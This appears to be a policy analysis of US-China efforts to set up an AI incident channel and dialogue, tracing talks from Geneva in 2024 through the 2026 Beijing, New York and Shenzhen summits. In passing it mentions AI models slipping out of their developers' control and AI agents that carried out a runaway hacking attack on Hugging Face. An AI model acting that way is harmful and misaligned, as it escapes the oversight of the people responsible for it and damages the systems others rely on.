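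China sometimes signs crisis agreements when relations are poor. War on the Rocks notes that the US and Chinese militaries concluded two memoranda after the 2014 indictment and set up their crisis communications working group in 2020, the year Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. Such arrangements have been harder to keep in use. The Pentagon calls the working group annual, but its November 2026 meeting was only the fourth in six years.

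An earlier agreement shows that signing a deal may not keep talks going. In August 2017 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Chinese counterpart, Fang Fenghui, signed an agreement in Beijing on a joint staff dialogue mechanism. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the mechanism was meant to mitigate crises by letting three-star officers communicate directly, reducing the risk of miscalculation. Fang lost his post within weeks and later went to prison for corruption. Thirteen months after the signing, Beijing postponed a joint staff meeting over American sanctions.

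### Proposals for protecting an AI incident channel

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for how military AI systems behave near another country's forces. A standalone agreement would keep incident handling separate from the broader policy dialogue, so a government could suspend the dialogue and still receive warnings, as the American–Russian cyber arrangement allowed after 2014.

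Formally separating the incident line from the AI Dialogue would be worthwhile because it would remove the risk that Beijing closes the line simply as part of halting the Dialogue. Beijing might still not answer, however. In August 2022 it left the defence telephone line formally open but then, by American accounts, did not return calls.

Some officials have wanted an explicit promise that politics will not interrupt a channel. Robert Gates came close to getting one in January 2011, when he met China's defence minister in Beijing and said afterwards that they strongly agreed military ties should be "solid, consistent and not subject to shifting political winds". Eight months later the PLA halted several exchanges over arms sales to Taiwan. Bessent made a similar claim in November 2026, when he said that competition over AI would not affect the presidents' agreement to keep humans involved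 in military decisions.

No court or third party can enforce such a promise. When one state breaks an agreement, the other usually stops honouring it too, as Washington did when it stopped sharing its New START data. That penalty makes no sense for an incident line, because if Beijing ignored an American warning about a runaway AI system, Washington would only endanger itself further by refusing to take the next Chinese warning. It could retaliate in other ways, such as sanctions, but that would widen the quarrel during an emergency.

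A promise could help in a smaller way by giving officials advance permission to answer. A Chinese duty officer who wanted to answer could point to a text that Xi had approved, instead of asking several leaders whether answering looked weak. The text would have to be explicit, with wording such as "each side will acknowledge a message within one hour, whatever the state of relations". Such a promise would be easier to keep than one to hold talks, because acknowledging a message concedes nothing.

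In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The classic example of frequent use is the Washington–Moscow hotline, which is tested hourly. But the US–Chinese defence line passed its tests and still failed when it was needed. A better drill would use an invented AI accident and require each duty officer to get a real answer from a senior official within a time limit. Beijing might refuse, since the results would reveal how slowly its system makes decisions, and Washington might be embarrassed by its own results.

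If each side named its duty officers, a caller would at least know whom to ring. United Nations members opened a similar global directory of contact points for cyber incidents in 2024, with periodic test messages to check that the contacts reply. A directory works only while it is current, and China's military purges have removed many senior officers. Listing an office staffed at all hours, along with the names of the people on duty, would reduce that problem. Named officers may also be more cautious, because everyone will know whom to blame for a wrong answer.

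The Institute for Security and Technology also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. A second route would protect an AI channel if the incident itself disabled or corrupted the networks carrying the warning, a danger that older lines did not face. The original hotline needed its radio backup because a Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each accidentally cut the cable.

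More equipment would do little about a deliberate refusal to answer, so the second route should go to a different institution. After the balloon incident, China's defence minister refused a call while its diplomats kept talking to Americans. A warning that the military ignored might therefore have reached the foreign ministry. But the two institutions could give conflicting answers. If a Chinese diplomat described an AI incident as an accident and an officer denied that it had happened, Washington would have to guess which of them knew more.

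War on the Rocks concludes from China's uneven record that Washington should reset its expectations of how Beijing will use crisis communications. One way to do that is to design a line that is useful even without a conversation. A written notice in an agreed format could identify the affected system, when the failure was noticed, the networks at risk and the steps that would contain it. Russia's warning before the Oreshnik launch and China's before its 2024 missile test suggest that governments will send such notices while refusing to negotiate. The receiving government could act on the information without deciding whether to speak to its rival. But it could not check the notice, and if it suspected an attack, it might see an instruction to shut down part of its network as the next stage of that attack.

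## Direct evidence: how AI talks have fared from 2023 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials have held only two publicly known formal sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The 859-day gap between them was longer than any of the halts with known dates that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but neither government ever declared the AI talks suspended.

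### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials took six months to arrange the first. On 14 May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Chinese technology and industry agencies also sent officials, but the choice of Yang as leader suggests that China saw the meeting largely as part of its relations with the United States.

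The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. On the same day, Biden sharply raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods. The meeting still went ahead, but this is weak evidence that the talks could withstand a political dispute, because both delegations were already in Geneva.

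Beijing had a good opportunity to suspend the AI talks two months later, when it halted arms control consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it left AI out of the announcement. In late August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round of AI talks with Chinese officials in Beijing, but it did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

Neither government publicly blamed a political incident for this. Beijing may have quietly refused, as it has turned down many military meetings without announcing a suspension, but the August discussion makes that less likely. A simpler explanation is that both governments let the talks lapse. Washington had gone to Geneva to discuss AI's risks and Beijing had used the meeting to complain about restrictions, so neither had an obvious reason to hurry back. Then Donald Trump took office, revoked Biden's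 main executive order on AI on his first day, and spent much of 2025 in a tariff war with China.

A new dialogue can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to end it. In one respect this is worse than a suspension, because officials on the other side can protest a suspension and ask for it to be reversed, as the Americans did within weeks in 2014.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking for this in public since at least May, when Paul Dean of the State Department urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

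The presidents could agree on this principle even while the arms control consultations were frozen, partly because it required little of them. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement also does not specify how far AI may help detect an incoming attack or advise the leader who has to respond, and it gives neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

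A declaration of this kind needs no meetings, so an angry government cannot suspend it as it would a dialogue. But the declaration gives officials no way to warn each other.

### The talks revive in 2026

Officials in both countries grew more worried about AI after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The model was better at cyberattacks than any earlier model. Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety.

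Scholars disagreed about how valuable this was. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the summit had helped to put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists convened at Stanford, was more cautious, and its introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Chow reported that by July the two governments had still announced few details.

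On Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent described this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

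Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed the subject but left out the American proposal. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. So for a few days Washington was announcing an agreement that Beijing had not confirmed.

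On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing evidently either did not count the earlier Geneva talks or considered them part of a different series. It was treating the new talks as a fresh start under trade officials, so neither side had to explain what had happened to the old ones.

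### Two texts and two names

The presidents' agreement appeared in separate texts on 25 and 26 September. The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's cabinet, the State Council, published the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

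| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

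The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together, and the differences look small. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording. The White House also wrote as if the Dialogue already existed, but on 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

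The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text does not use the term. The Trump administration applies it to all AI, so in practice the two channels should cover the same incidents. Elsewhere, though, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, and a government could use that narrower meaning to avoid reporting the failure of an ordinary model.

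### What the incident channel lacks

Two months after the agreement, the two governments had still not explained publicly how the incident channel would work. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz had found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

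Chinese negotiators had apparently left these points for later because they ran short of time. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the talks to that effect. It sets out what November's talks should decide:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how soon, and with what information
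- what happens if a government fails to report

The last item is more demanding than anything in Bessent's public descriptions of the channel. The commentary argues that the arrangement cannot remain a verbal promise, and that without reports nobody can compile a record of cases and learn from it how the risks develop. Like the Chinese delegation in Geneva, it also calls for giving more countries a voice in AI governance.

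The two sides clearly agree that a model out of its developer's control is an incident. If criminals instead used a freely available Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington would probably expect a warning, or at least a reply, because Bessent wants protocols for "non-state actors". But Beijing could say that the model had done what its users asked and that the attack was an ordinary crime.

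How a government responds to an alert may matter even more than what triggers it. A government that receives a warning might ask for the laboratory's records, demand that the laboratory shut the model down, or tell the press. The sender will want to know which response to expect before it calls. If Beijing reported an accident and Washington used the report to justify sanctions on the company, Beijing would be unlikely to report the next one.

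### Shenzhen and the missing November session

In a 10 November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to The Straits Times, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A 12 November China Daily editorial argued that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

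Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. Both governments included the Lima commitment in their accounts of that meeting, whereas Xinhua's account of Shenzhen has only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent also did not define "major", so it is unclear whether the term covers a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets.

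It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Both governments may count the summit, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the Dialogue. But two presidents cannot settle what an incident report should contain in a few minutes of talk about AI, and there seems to be no public report of AI officials meeting separately. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's essay for Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Abiri was already proposing another topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

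By 5 December neither government seems to have announced a separate session, an office to run the channel, or a procedure for alerts. They may have met quietly, as Sullivan and Wang Yi did in Vienna in 2023. If they did not, the Dialogue's first date passed without a meeting even though relations were good, and the precedent is Geneva rather than any of China's suspensions.

### What the talks are worth to each side

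A government is less likely to suspend talks it values. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that the United States should value them as a matter of "self-preservation". According to Chow, she said that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it has failed. In her view, a country that stays away has no chance to understand the other's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it".

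This is a good argument to put to an American sceptic who thinks dialogue is a favour to China, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they believe Washington wants the talks as a source of intelligence, they have good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements and keep the engineers at home. The argument also supports the Dialogue more strongly than the incident channel, because a careful government would use that channel to disclose only what the other side needed to contain the damage.

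There are several reasons to doubt the talks. Trump's reluctance over guardrails suggests that he would not accept any rule that slowed American companies, and China Daily's complaint suggests that Beijing will keep bringing up export controls even if they are not on the agenda. Leaving those controls out has protected the talks from the most bitter dispute over AI. But it also means China would give up less by walking out, because the talks exclude the subject on which it most wants concessions.

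Others see the September agreements as an attempt to make good relations depend less on Trump and Xi personally. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That fairly describes the intention, but neither side has yet publicly named an office to handle working-level contact on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke as though he and Xi were enough, promising that there would never be a problem "[a]s long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

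### The strains of 2026

The AI talks have continued despite considerable friction. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes the quarrels before the May summit, and AsiaOne and Ng report those in November.

| When | Strain | What happened to AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the May summit | US sanctions on Chinese satellite-imagery firms and oil refineries over Iran | The presidents agreed to new talks |
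| Before the May summit | A White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI | The same |
| 48 hours before Trump landed | Charges against a Californian mayor as an illegal Chinese agent | The same |
| November | Claims, which Beijing denied, that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence; he resigned | By Bessent's account, the matter did not come up in Shenzhen |
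| 16 November | New US limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad | The presidents discussed AI three days later |
| 20 November | Bessent's complaint about "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks | No known effect by early December |

The chip restrictions are the most impressive case because they concerned AI itself and came at an awkward moment. Beijing could have cited them as a reason to drop AI from the Shenzhen agenda. In 2014, it suspended the cyber working group about an hour after a US action on cyber issues.

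Still, this record is weak evidence of how AI talks would fare in a real crisis. The first three strains came before the Dialogue existed, so they tested only whether the governments would agree to start one. The other three led to no suspensions, but by the method used earlier for arms packages, that result is compatible with an underlying suspension rate anywhere from zero to 56 per cent. The incident channel seems not to have been operating, so it could not have been suspended.

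Both leaders also badly wanted their summits. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and a quarrel with its most important guest would have spoiled the occasion. Ng notes that Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. The AI agreement in September also came out of a summit that Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel over arms sales to Taiwan. The talks have done well while the presidents had reasons to meet, but they have not been tested without those reasons.

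The chip restrictions may have hurt China less than they seem to. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He had an interest in saying so, since it made the American position look strong. But if he was right, China had already begun to do without the chips it was losing access to.

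Most importantly, neither government has yet blamed the other for a serious AI incident. When Bessent complained about cyberattacks, he criticized Chinese models but did not publicly accuse the Chinese state of directing the attacks. The runaway hacking attack he discussed in September involved American companies. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, and Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. He told CNBC that laboratories must answer for what they build and could slow down at any time.

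If American officials applied that rule to a Chinese laboratory, they would blame the company rather than Beijing, which would be free to help. But OpenAI is a familiar American firm whose executives Congress can summon. If a Chinese model did similar damage, many Americans would assume the company had acted for its government, and Bessent would be under pressure to agree.

### Trade officials in charge

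In 2024 the National Security Council and China's foreign ministry ran the AI talks. In 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng, the two governments' chief trade negotiators, took them over, which brought AI into the two countries' most active official channel. The September meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations since May 2025, or about one every two months, whereas the earlier AI talks had only one meeting.

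The arrangement gives AI talks some protection from political incidents. Beijing did not include trade talks among those it suspended in August 2022, and trade negotiators kept meeting through the rare earths dispute of October 2025. If AI is on their agenda, officials can discuss it without a separate invitation that either side might refuse. To stop that discussion, a government angry about Taiwan or a spying case would have to cancel the meeting and damage its own trade interests, or drop AI from the agenda and explain why.

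It also exposes AI talks to every trade dispute. In early November, Greer pressed He to keep China's promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals, while the Chinese side objected to American economic restrictions (Sedensky 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). Negotiators who are already trading concessions on these issues will be tempted to include AI. Beijing could offer faster incident reports in return for chips, or slow the reports down when Washington raises a tariff. Counternarcotics cooperation resumed in 2023 alongside a similar concession.

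Bessent does not control all the American decisions that could upset the talks. The Commerce Department issued the chip restrictions of 16 November, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip policy before playing it down. Diplomats were in a similar position in 2014, when the Justice Department's indictment led China to suspend the cyber working group. A Treasury secretary has more influence over his colleagues than those diplomats had, but he may still learn of a damaging step too late to stop it.

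Trade officials are also a poor choice to run an incident channel. If a Chinese model were spreading through American networks, He Lifeng would have to ask the company, the internet regulator and the security ministry what had happened before he could tell Bessent anything useful, and Bessent would then have to pass the answer to people who understood it. That delay might be tolerable for a meeting every two months, but it would waste hours in an emergency. Trade officials can reasonably host the Dialogue, but the channel needs its own technical staff, and a dispute over soybeans should not be able to interrupt their work.

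Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If they fail to extend it, the officials responsible for setting up the AI channel will also be running a tariff war against each other.
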